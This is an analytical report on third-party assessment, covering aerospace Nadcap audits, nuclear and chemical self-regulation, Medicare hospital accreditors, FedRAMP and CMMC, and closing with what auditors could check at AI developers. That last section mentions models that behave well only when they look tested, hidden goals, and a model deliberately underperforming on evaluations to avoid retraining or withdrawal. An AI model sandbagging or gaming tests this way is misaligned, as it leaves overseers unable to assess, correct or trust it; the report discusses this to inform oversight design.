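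Even a rare penalty can worry a shop owner who expects to lose most of the shop's aerospace work after a failure. Suppose 1% of audits end in failure and a shop has three accreditations, each audited every 24 months. The shop would have 15 audits over ten years and, if the risk is the same each time, a 14% chance of failing at least one.

PRI could make the rate more informative by publishing failures at first audits separately from failures at later ones. It could also publish how many product findings it downgraded and how many suppliers withdrew during an audit. Outsiders could start by saving a copy of the public register each month and counting the names that disappear. Some of those suppliers would have closed or changed their line of work, so someone would have to call them to find out why they left the register.

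### When the buyer cannot stop buying

How much a prime loses by dropping its only supplier for a process depends on how soon another shop can take over. As an invented example, suppose a prime has six weeks of treated parts in stock and needs 30 weeks to approve a new shop. If it drops its only supplier, it will go 24 weeks without parts, which at $2 million a week costs $48 million. If it already has a second approved shop that needs eight weeks to expand, the gap is two weeks and costs $4 million. If there is a 2% chance each year that the prime will have to drop its main supplier, the second shop saves it an average of $880,000 a year. This is why a buyer might pay for a second source it seldom uses. The second source also makes the threat of exclusion believable, because the main supplier can do the same calculation.

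Contracts often let a buyer keep using a supplier that fails. Sonaca North America, which makes aircraft structures, lists Nadcap among its suppliers' quality requirements. But its terms let it approve a supplier that falls short of the minimum "based on business needs", unless this conflicts with its own customers' requirements. Sonaca can therefore make an exception on accreditation if no prime or other customer requires it. Its suppliers have 30 days to report the loss of a certification, so if Sonaca relied on this notice alone, it could keep ordering from an unaccredited shop for a month.

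Airbus also keeps the decision for itself. In a letter about an outside test laboratory's qualification, it "reserves the right" to withdraw or suspend that qualification for reasons that include problems with Nadcap accreditation. Some discretion is sensible, since losing accreditation over late paperwork is less alarming than losing it over false results. But discretion also lets a buyer excuse a supplier because the buyer needs its parts.

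Nadcap can also extend an accreditation past its expiry date. Thermal Processing (2020) explains that if an audit is delayed, a staff engineer can extend the accreditation by up to three months, and the task group can extend it up to a year past the original date. A supplier on a 24-month interval could therefore go three years without an audit. PRI was rescheduling audits because of the pandemic at the time, and it would have been unfair to punish suppliers because an auditor couldn't travel. But a scheme that allows year-long extensions, even for good reasons, should publish how often it grants them.

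A buyer that depends on one supplier may keep buying from it after finding defects in its work, as Boeing did with Spirit AeroSystems. Spirit built the fuselage of the 737, and Boeing had no other source. In 2023 the companies disclosed incorrectly installed tail fittings and badly drilled holes in a pressure bulkhead, the wall that seals the rear of the cabin. That October Boeing agreed to give Spirit $100 million for tooling and equipment and to pay more for sections of the 787.

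Boeing also accepted fuselages with known defects and repaired them in its own factory. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the fuselage in the 2024 door-plug accident had arrived with damaged rivets. Workers removed the door plug to reach the rivets, and it was reinstalled without the bolts that held it in place. Boeing began refusing defective fuselages only in March 2024, two months after the accident. It delivered 83 aircraft in the first quarter of that year, down from 130 a year earlier, although closer FAA checks also slowed production. Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit in December 2025.

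The Spirit case shows that a buyer may tolerate poor work for a long time when refusing it would stop the production line. It doesn't show a prime ignoring a failed Nadcap audit, since there is no public record that Spirit had lost a Nadcap accreditation. A buyer that depends this heavily on a supplier can more believably threaten milder penalties. It can inspect every unit before it leaves the supplier and charge the supplier for the work, or give new orders to someone else while the old ones continue.

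### Responsible Care, which expelled nobody

The chemical industry tried to raise its standards without any threat from buyers. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to a set of principles and six codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and process safety. But they assessed their own progress, and the association expelled no members for breaking the codes during the programme's first decade.

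King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Their data covered about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry, and followed the changes over time.

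Members were dirtier than comparable companies before the programme started, and they did not improve faster afterwards. If anything, they improved more slowly. Dirty factories often have cheap ways to cut emissions that clean ones have already used, which should have made it easier for members to improve. A company could benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expensive work to others, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

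The study was not an experiment, and companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not show. The codes also covered more than emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that participation made accidents roughly 70% less likely. The two results are compatible. Much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours, but an explosion damages the company's own plant, so its managers have a reason to follow good safety advice even if nobody will punish them for ignoring it.

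In the 2000s the association made outside certification a condition of membership, and a member that refuses it can lose its membership. Independent auditors now examine members' management systems at headquarters and at a sample of plants. But they certify only the management system, and a plant with a good system can still pollute heavily. King and Lenox's data end several years before this change, so their result isn't evidence against the certified programme. Comparing members' emissions before and after certification would be a first test of the programme, but regulation and plant closures also changed emissions over those years.

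### INPO, which has a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a US nuclear power station belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends around two weeks at each station. The team watches people work, interviews them and reviews the station's records. INPO then gives the station a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5.

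The chief executives learn one another's results at a private annual meeting. A poor rating is embarrassing in front of peers who run similar plants and know what good work looks like. Those peers also have a reason to be annoyed, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public or the government against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of INPO, describes this shared risk.

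Poor ratings can also raise an operator's insurance premiums, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when it sets them. The insurer also requires INPO membership, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), requires operators to carry property insurance. An operator that left INPO could therefore have trouble keeping its insurance and, eventually, its licence.

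Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, a station in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the station for years, but the company that ran it was slow to respond. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the station to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the company's directors, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended on the regulator having powers that INPO lacked.

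American reactors became much more reliable in the decades after Three Mile Island, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. INPO's confidential ratings may encourage staff to speak openly, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether low-rated stations had more trouble later. The system has missed serious problems. Neither INPO nor the NRC caught the damage at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio before 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

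### Who can afford to exclude a supplier?

Neither programme relied on frequent expulsions, but a bad performer had much more to lose under INPO. The organisations that could impose the penalty also had different incentives. A trade association that expels a member loses that member's fees and admits that the industry has a problem. A regulator that closes a reactor loses no electricity sales, although it may face political pressure if power becomes scarce. An aircraft maker is somewhere in between, because bad parts harm its business but dropping a supplier could leave it without parts.

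The comparison therefore suggests that exclusion is more believable when the organisation that imposes it can withstand the consequences. For Nadcap's primes, having a second source matters as much as the rule in the contract. Primes that have one can enforce the rule without help from a regulator, but those that don't would benefit from having someone with no responsibility for the production schedule who can stop the work.

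However, comparing only two programmes can't show that sanctions caused the difference. INPO had fewer members, and their plants were similar. In its early years, most members were local monopolies that could share information without helping a competitor. Chemical companies made thousands of different products and competed with one another. The outcomes also differ. King and Lenox measured pollution, while INPO mainly tried to prevent accidents, which Responsible Care also seems to have done well. A programme that began to expel companies but otherwise kept the same members, codes and auditors would provide better evidence.

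## What happened when governments made private assessment a condition of payment?

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, pays a hospital only if it meets federal health and safety rules. Few hospitals can afford to lose that income, so the government has about as much power over them as aircraft makers have over a heat treater. Since Medicare began in the 1960s, it has let private accreditors do much of the inspecting. The government later took a similar approach when buying cloud computing and protecting military data on contractors' computers.

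In each programme, the assessed organisation generally chooses and pays its assessor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The programmes differ in how the government re-checks the assessor's work and in what it does when it is dissatisfied with the result.

### Hospitals can choose their inspector

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gives a hospital two ways to show that it follows the rules. A state agency can survey the hospital on CMS's behalf, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor whose programme CMS has approved. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS "deems" it to comply. The hospital then has supplier accreditation, and CMS's approval of the accreditor works as assessor accreditation.

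Before CMS approves an accreditor, it compares the accreditor's standards, survey methods and training with its own and reviews the accreditor's finances. An approval lasts up to six years. The accreditor must resurvey each hospital within 36 months, without advance notice.

Private accreditors covered 82% of Medicare's hospitals in fiscal 2021, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The Joint Commission, a non-profit that predates Medicare, accredited 2,922 of the 3,509 accredited hospitals. A hospital that dislikes the Joint Commission can switch to one of three smaller accreditors or have the state agency assess it instead.

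### What the second survey found

For decades, CMS checked accreditors by having state surveyors fully resurvey a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without seeing its findings. CMS then looked for serious deficiencies, meaning those that substantially limit a hospital's ability to give adequate care or that endanger patients. If the state found one and the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable, CMS counted it as a deficiency the accreditor had missed.

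| | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 (to March) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals surveyed twice | 99 | 40 |
| State found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| Accreditor had missed at least one | 42 | 18 |
| Missed, as a share of all hospitals surveyed twice | 42% | 45% |

CMS calls the last row the disparity rate. The rate understates the problem in one way, because it includes hospitals with no serious deficiency to miss, which were about half the total. In 2019, accreditors missed at least one serious deficiency at 88% of the 48 hospitals that had any.

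Accreditors were already missing serious deficiencies in the early 2000s. In *Medicare* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined second surveys of 500 hospitals from 2000 to 2002. The states found serious deficiencies at 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had failed to detect the problem at 123 of those, or 78%. GAO also found that the Joint Commission's special status in Medicare law kept CMS from using powers it had over other accreditors. Congress ended that status in 2008, but accreditors went on missing serious deficiencies. In *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems*, Plunkett reports a disparity rate of 46% for fiscal 2016, up from 38% and 39% in earlier years.

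The rate also overstates the accreditors' failures in some ways. An accreditor that found four of five serious deficiencies at a hospital gets no credit for the four. Conditions can change in 60 days, and a hospital may relax once its accreditor has left. Many of the deficiencies concern the building, such as poor fire safety, rather than medical care. Home health agencies, which treat patients at home and have no building to inspect, had a disparity rate of only 8% in 2019. But buildings don't explain the whole rate, because in the same year the Joint Commission missed serious health and safety deficiencies at 31% of its re-surveyed hospitals and building deficiencies at 23%.

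The samples are also small. The 2019 figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the 2020 figure about fifteen, so the rise from 42% to 45% is too small to show a real change. It would also help to know how often two state teams disagree about the same hospital, because if they often do, some of the "missed" deficiencies are differences of opinion.

Even so, accreditors rarely refuse a hospital. In fiscal 2021 the Joint Commission denied accreditation four times in 913 hospital surveys, while DNV, its largest rival, denied it 13 times in 167. Part of the gap comes from CMS's rules, which require a denial when an accreditor finds a serious deficiency on its first survey of a hospital. DNV did proportionally more first surveys. But even if every denial came from a first survey, the Joint Commission would have denied 11% of first-time applicants and DNV 31%. CMS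 has found that accreditors sometimes rate a deficiency as less serious than their own notes justify, which would reduce denials. DNV may get worse applicants, and the few second surveys of its hospitals found that it had missed deficiencies at least as often as the Joint Commission did.

### Did patients do any worse?

Lam, Figueroa and Feyman (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared patient outcomes at accredited hospitals with outcomes at hospitals that state agencies had surveyed. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*, by Commins, reports that there were 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 state-surveyed ones. The study used the records of more than 4.2 million Medicare patients.

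Patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days of admission for one of 15 common medical conditions in 10.2% of cases, compared with 10.6% at state-surveyed hospitals. That difference was too uncertain to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Death rates after surgery were 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had a slightly lower readmission rate for medical conditions, 22.4% compared with 23.2%, but their patients rated their experience a little lower. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by another organization.

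Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, objected that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. He cited a count of 170 published articles on accreditation or certification, of which 79% had favourable results and 2% negative ones. A count like this gives a small survey the same weight as a study of millions of patients, and journals are more likely to publish favourable results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, also found 15 studies with a positive effect on patients' clinical outcomes, five with no effect and none with an overall harm. Some of the positive studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with an accreditor's standards, but a well-run hospital is likely both to comply and to have fewer deaths.

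Lam and colleagues tested whether private inspection gives worse results than public inspection, and found no sign that it does. They could not test whether inspection itself works, because they had no uninspected hospitals for comparison. Their finding is moderately good news for a government that wants to delegate inspection. It is also hard to reconcile with the second surveys, unless many of the deficiencies that the accreditors missed have little effect on deaths, or state-surveyed hospitals develop just as many deficiencies between visits.

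### Selling advice to the hospitals they inspect

Some accreditors also sell consulting, typically mock surveys in which consultants simulate the real visit and write up what they find. In 2018, after The Wall Street Journal had raised concerns about this practice, CMS asked for comments on whether it created a conflict of interest and received 128. About half the commenters, mostly accreditors and hospitals that used the services, saw no conflict, and the rest disagreed.

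The critics said an accreditor might overlook faults at a consulting client to make its advice seem effective, or exaggerate faults at other hospitals to sell them advice. In the incentive inequality for auditors, consulting fees increase the profit an auditor protects by issuing a false pass. PRI avoids this conflict of interest by forbidding Nadcap auditors to help suppliers write their corrective actions.

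CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a final rule published in June 2026, restricts the practice without ending it. From 16 June 2027, an accreditor may not sell consulting to a hospital:

- before its first survey of that hospital;
- in the 12 months before a repeat survey;
- in response to a complaint that the accreditor itself has received.

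An accreditor may still sell a hospital advice in the first two years of the usual three-year cycle. Its consulting staff must be separate from its surveyors, and surveyors may not market the service. These limits should stop the most obvious abuse, a mock survey just before the real one. But an accreditor that earns consulting fees for two years and hopes to earn them again after the next survey still has a reason to keep the hospital happy. A complete ban would have been simpler to enforce, and hospitals could have bought the same advice from independent consultants or from an accreditor that doesn't inspect them.

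The rule also keeps surveyors and other staff away from hospitals where they or their close relatives have had an interest in the past two years. CMS had recently found two cases of surveyors who worked for a facility that their employer was accrediting. Accreditors must also adopt Medicare's wording as their minimum standard. CMS (2026) lists problems behind the changes, including accreditors that told facilities about visits in advance and facilities that kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them.

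CMS estimates that the rule would cost each of the nine accreditors $287,341 on average. That is less than 1% of yearly revenue for the four largest but 29% for the smallest, so the rule could leave hospitals with fewer accreditors to choose from. That would make it harder for hospitals to seek out a lenient accreditor, but also to leave a careless one.

### The end of the blind re-check

The same rule abolishes the second survey, which CMS suspended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. CMS had proposed keeping it alongside a newer method, but decided to drop it after most commenters on the proposal asked it to. They argued that two full surveys in 60 days were a burden and that a later visit could not fairly test an earlier one.

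Under the new method, government observers accompany the accreditor's surveyors and judge how they work, so they can see things that a second survey would miss. In a pilot of 30 visits in 2018 and 2019, they found that some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Some relied on yes-or-no questions, and surveyors sometimes accepted a hospital's word without checking a document or watching the work. An accreditor that does badly will have to submit a correction plan, which CMS can publish.

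But being observed can change how surveyors and hospitals behave. CMS says a later pilot, in 2023 and 2024, eased its fear that accreditors would send their best teams to observed surveys, and it wants to observe future surveys without warning the accreditor or the hospital. The same team may still be more careful when a government observer is present. Hospitals also seem to react to being watched. Medicare patients admitted during the weeks of Joint Commission visits died slightly less often than those admitted in the weeks before and after.

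The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* uses the old term, "disparity rate", for the results of the observed visits. The new rate is not comparable with the old one, because a fall from, say, 42% to 10% could come entirely from the change of method. In Gujarat, unannounced re-measurements revealed the false readings, and CMS has now given up its nearest equivalent. CMS would have done better to keep a small blind sample to measure what accreditors miss, and to use observers to find out why they miss it.

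### Cloud services and FedRAMP

A cloud service stores data and runs software for a customer on the vendor's computers. Each federal agency once vetted the services it used on its own, so a vendor with ten agency customers could face ten security reviews. In 2011 the government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to let agencies share one review, much as Nadcap's primes share an audit.

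The vendor hires an accredited assessment firm to test the service against a list of security controls, with 323 controls for services of moderate sensitivity and 410 for the highest level. On the most common route, an agency that wants the service then does its own review and authorises it. Finally, FedRAMP's office examines the whole file, and other agencies can reuse the result.

FedRAMP authorisation has been slow and expensive. Vendors commonly needed a year or more, and in a January 2024 GAO report, agencies and vendors estimated their costs at anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. FedRAMP then sped up, issuing more than 100 authorisations in fiscal 2025, over twice the previous year's total, and bringing the number of authorised services to more than 400. It did this with a smaller staff. ProPublica reports that about two dozen employees remain after the Trump administration's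 cuts and that the annual budget is $10 million, the lowest in a decade.

The reporters' 2026 investigation examined GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government work. The Justice Department authorised it in early 2020, and FedRAMP received the file that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail, but Microsoft never did. By October 2023 FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review, about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, and held 18 technical sessions with the company. It ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorisation.

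A new director restarted the review in 2024. The new team finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services and found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed weaknesses. The team's summary described a "lack of confidence" in judging the system's overall security. FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team reasoned that a refusal would affect agencies already using it.

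The assessors also had doubts. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms Microsoft had hired in turn, both privately admitted they could not get the information needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence what they would not put in a report for a paying client. This helped FedRAMP's staff, but an agency that read only the official assessment would not have learned of the doubts. The factory auditors created the same problem when they gave brands their worst findings orally.

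FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with the decision, stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft had earlier told ProPublica that it enlisted Kratos both to guide it through the first authorisations and to handle the yearly assessments afterwards.

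Microsoft calls the reporting flawed and the review comprehensive. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, said there was no standard for the diagrams, so the company could not know when it had done enough. He also said FedRAMP should accept the findings of assessors it had approved. He is right that a requirement should state what evidence will satisfy it, as Nadcap's question about light meters does. But FedRAMP says it gave Microsoft a template. And if a government must accept every finding from an approved assessor, it has no way to discover that the approval was a mistake.

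Re-checking worked here in that FedRAMP's reviewers noticed within months what was missing. The reviewers failed because agencies could use the service during the review. By 2024 the government depended on GCC High much as Boeing depended on Spirit's fuselages. FedRAMP could have kept its bargaining power by barring new agencies from adopting any service that still had major questions unanswered after a review deadline. The agencies already using GCC High would still have been a problem, but a smaller one.

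### What FedRAMP 20x changes

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x. Under the older process, a vendor writes a security plan that can run to hundreds of pages, and an assessor checks it through interviews, tests and samples of evidence such as screenshots. This evidence starts to go out of date as soon as the assessment ends. Under 20x, the vendor shows that it meets a shorter list of security goals, and automated checks supply as much of the evidence as possible in machine-readable form. For example, if a goal requires every administrator to log in with a second factor, a program can check all the accounts every day, whereas an assessor might check 20 of them once a year. The first pilot covered low-risk services and dropped the requirement for an agency sponsor. A pilot for moderate-risk services followed in late 2025.

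Automated checks should catch an accidental change to a setting in March that might not be found until December in a yearly assessment. They also address sampling, one of the main weaknesses of a scheduled audit. However, the checks still run on the vendor's systems, and the vendor often writes them. A check that leaves out one group of accounts can report perfect compliance every day, even if those accounts don't comply. The assessor therefore has to test the program that produces the evidence instead of examining the evidence itself, which takes different skills.

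Automation would also have done little to help with GCC High, because the reviewers could not tell how the system fitted together. The General Services Administration, the purchasing agency that houses FedRAMP, now says the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. ProPublica points out that many agencies lack the staff to do this. FedRAMP also has fewer staff than before, so more of the burden falls on the assessor, whom the vendor pays, just as agencies are adopting cloud-based AI tools.

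### Defence contractors that graded themselves

The Pentagon first tried to manage without assessors. By the end of 2017, contractors that held sensitive but unclassified military information had to meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company in effect promised that it complied by accepting the contract. Such information was a target for theft. In 2018, Chinese government hackers reportedly took 614 gigabytes of material on submarine warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network.

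In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general visited contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Some had not enforced strong passwords or a second login factor. The following year the Pentagon began to require companies to score themselves and report the result. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, so the worst possible score is −203. This made a company's promise to meet the requirements more specific, but it still relied on the company's own assessment.

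The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) so that it would no longer have to trust contractors' own assessments of their security. The first version, in January 2020, had five levels and would have required an outside assessment of every contractor it covered. After complaints about the cost to small firms, the Pentagon cut it to three levels in November 2021 and restored self-assessment for the least sensitive work.

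| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an outside firm, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3, a contractor that meets at least 80% of the requirements can get a conditional pass if its gaps are not too serious. It then has 180 days to close them. At every level, a senior official must confirm each year that the company still complies. The requirement also applies to subcontractors that handle the same information, so a small machine shop may need a certificate because a prime contractor sends it a drawing.

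After an outside assessment, the contractor must keep the evidence for six years, along with a digital fingerprint of each file. If someone changes a file, its fingerprint no longer matches. These rules address a weakness exposed by the Sapa case, where investigators could not recover the original files for a suspect order. They make a later cover-up much harder, but they can't show that the evidence was true when the assessor saw it.

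### Building a market for assessors

The Pentagon made a new private non-profit, now called the Cyber AB, responsible for approving assessors. It gave the Cyber AB no money, so the organization had to rely on fees from the people it would train and approve. In September 2020 the Cyber AB's website advertised sponsorships costing up to $500,000. Critics called this "pay to play", because a sponsor might also want the organization's approval. The Cyber AB withdrew the offer, and its chairman and another board member soon left.

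The Pentagon has since added several protections. The Cyber AB must meet the international standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011, and a separate organisation must handle the training and certification of individual assessors. Government assessors examine each assessment firm's network before the firm can start work. Nobody may assess a company they helped prepare for CMMC in the previous three years, which is stricter than Medicare's new rule on consulting. But in January 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had no adequate way to ensure firms met all the conditions before they became assessors.

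CMMC took almost six years to reach contracts. From 10 November 2025, new contracts could require a self-assessment at Level 1 or 2. Under the rule, the second phase starts on 10 November 2026, when outside certification at Level 2 becomes a normal condition of contracts that need it. Level 3 follows a year later, and the full programme takes effect in November 2028. Officials can waive the requirement for a particular purchase.

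When the phase-in began, fewer than 100 firms were authorised to carry out Level 2 assessments, and several hundred companies had passed one. The Pentagon expects about 76,600 companies to need outside certification eventually. Each would need an assessment every three years, which makes more than 25,000 a year, so 100 firms would each have to complete about one every working day. The number of firms will grow, and a large one can run several assessments at once. But if there were a long queue, officials would have a reason to grant waivers, and assessment firms could be tempted to hire inexperienced assessors. The Pentagon estimates that assessment costs a small company about $105,000 over three years, excluding spending on the security itself.

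### Punishing a false statement

In the first phase of CMMC, the Pentagon still relied mostly on contractors' own scores. Its main tool against contractors who lie about their scores is the False Claims Act, a Civil War law that lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person can bring a case on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. In 2021 the Justice Department said it would use the law against contractors that knowingly misrepresent their cybersecurity.

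MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, settled such a case for $4.6 million in March 2025. In January 2021 it had reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It also admitted using an outside company to host its email without making sure the host met security standards equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level. The whistleblower received $851,000.

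The consultant who found MORSECORP's true score could do the company little harm by reporting it only to the company. The whistleblower could do more by going to the government, and had a financial reason to. At Sapa, falsification went on for years while people inside the company complained to its managers. A law that pays insiders to go to the government makes discovery more likely without extra audits and without waiting for a hack or a failed rocket launch.

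The government must show, however, that the company knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, so a company that makes a careless but honest mistake usually escapes punishment. A vague requirement also makes a false statement hard to prove, and a company could reasonably defend itself by citing the missing standards for diagrams that Bergin complained about. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that if the government knows about a violation and keeps paying, this is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't important to the payment. A buyer that waives a rule or accepts a product with known gaps may therefore lose its right to punish the supplier for those gaps later.

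The government can also bring criminal charges over what a supplier tells its assessors. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee. It accuses her of hiding a cloud platform's defects from the outside assessors and telling colleagues to do the same during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture faces no charges and says it reported the matter itself.

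### Who picks, pays and re-checks

| Programme | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare hospitals | The hospital, from accreditors that CMS has approved | The hospital | Until 2020, state surveyors repeated a sample of the accreditors' hospital surveys (about 7% of them in fiscal 2019); under the new rule, observers watch a sample |
| FedRAMP | The vendor, from accredited firms | The vendor | The agency that buys the service and FedRAMP's staff, mainly by reviewing the file |
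| CMMC Level 2, outside assessment | The contractor, from authorised firms | The contractor | The Cyber AB oversees the firms; the Pentagon can assess a contractor again, and its result prevails |
| CMMC Level 3 | The government | The government pays its own assessors | The government does the assessment itself |

The government both chooses and pays the assessor only at CMMC's highest level, which the Pentagon expects to cover about 1,500 companies. It probably could not staff the other 75,000 assessments. But whoever pays for an assessment need not choose the assessor, as Gujarat's later system of random assignment and fixed fees shows. The Cyber AB or CMS could assign assessors at random and still bill the contractor or hospital. This would be harder for FedRAMP, because a complicated cloud system takes months to learn, but FedRAMP could at least choose the firm for the first assessment.

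Re-checks matter most while suppliers choose their own assessors, and only Medicare's re-checks produced a regular estimate of how often assessors miss something serious. The Pentagon has the power to re-assess contractors, and it could produce a similar estimate for CMMC by re-assessing a random sample and publishing the results. Re-assessing 100 newly certified companies a year would make the estimate about as precise as Medicare's was in 2019. Re-assessing only companies that already look suspicious would catch more offenders per visit, but it would reveal little about the assessors who passed everyone else.

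## What could an assessor check at an AI developer?

A hospital surveyor can look for a blocked fire exit, and a cybersecurity assessor can look for a missing second login factor. An assessor at an AI developer could make similar checks, but would also look for faults that nobody can yet detect reliably, such as a model that behaves well only in situations that look like tests.

Inspecting a finished AI model, like inspecting a heat-treated part, can't fully show how it will perform. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set automatically during training, and testers can try only a tiny share of the requests it might receive. This is a good reason to audit how the developer made the model as well as the model itself.

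### How far the comparison with heat treating goes

Auditing a furnace works because metallurgists know how its temperature affects the metal. For example, a shop hardens 4340, a common aircraft steel, by heating and quenching it, then reheats it to make it less brittle. Steel reheated to about 200 °C is nearly twice as strong as steel reheated to 650 °C, though less tough. Engineers learned this by breaking many test bars, and they wrote the results into specifications. If an auditor finds that a furnace ran too hot, the customer's engineers can estimate how that affected the parts.

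AI developers have no such table. A developer can record what data it used, how long it trained the model and what safety training it added, but nobody can convert those records into a probability that the model will deceive a user. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), write that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that AI progress has outpaced several practices that developers use to manage risk. The institute wants to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Nadcap's audit questions can't go beyond published specifications, and under the same rule an AI assessor could ask very few questions about a model's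 behaviour.

In some ways a model is easier to test than a part. Measuring a part's strength often destroys it, and the next part may differ because it came from a cooler corner of the furnace. A developer can make perfect copies of a model and test one of them millions of times. However, a model that refuses 10,000 dangerous requests may agree to the next one because it is worded differently. The developer can also change a model's instructions, filters and tools from one day to the next, whereas a steel bracket changes little after it is made.

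The table sorts the main things an assessor might look at by how much current methods can settle.

| Subject | What an assessor could establish now | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Who can read or copy them, and whether a hired team of hackers can get in | Whether a better team could |
| Access controls | What staff and AI agents have permission to do inside the company | Whether someone with permission will misuse it |
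| Incident reporting | Whether staff investigated the incidents they knew about | How many incidents nobody noticed |
| Promised tests | Whether the developer ran them and reported all the results | Whether the tests were good enough |
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether the model showed them when testers tried to bring them out | Whether more skilled testers would have succeeded |
| Hidden goals | Whether any test found signs of them | Whether the model has goals that no test revealed |

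Security, access, incident reports and test records are ordinary things to audit. It's also easy to see how access controls limit theft, because a thief who takes over an account can't use it to copy files that the account can't open. Good security protects a model from people and may limit what a misbehaving model can reach, but it doesn't make the model honest.

Assessing a model's capabilities and goals depends on unsettled science, and evidence that a model lacks a capability or goal is much weaker than evidence that it has one. If a tester gets a model to write a working cyberattack, the model can write one. If the tester fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have lacked skill or time. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also describes how a model might deliberately do badly because a good result could lead to it being retrained or withdrawn.

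If assessors recorded the same details at every developer, researchers could look for practices that tend to come before fewer incidents. But there are only a few frontier developers, far fewer than the test bars metallurgists had to compare, and each developer changes many things at once, so it could take years to find out which change mattered.

### What the existing standards certify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO 9001. It sets requirements for a management system, so an auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on the public, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Any more specific audit would need these things in place, because an assessor can only examine risk decisions that the company has recorded.

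The standard sets no pass mark for a model's behaviour. The company decides which of its activities the certificate covers and, largely, how much risk to accept. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model after a careful, well-documented process and still keep its certificate. General quality audits have the same gap, whereas Nadcap's checklists set specific limits.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers assessor accreditation. It applies to the firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for such firms. These include what auditors need to know, which should keep out those who know nothing about AI. It doesn't require anything more of the developer, and even an excellent auditor can't fail a model for breaching a limit that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't contain.

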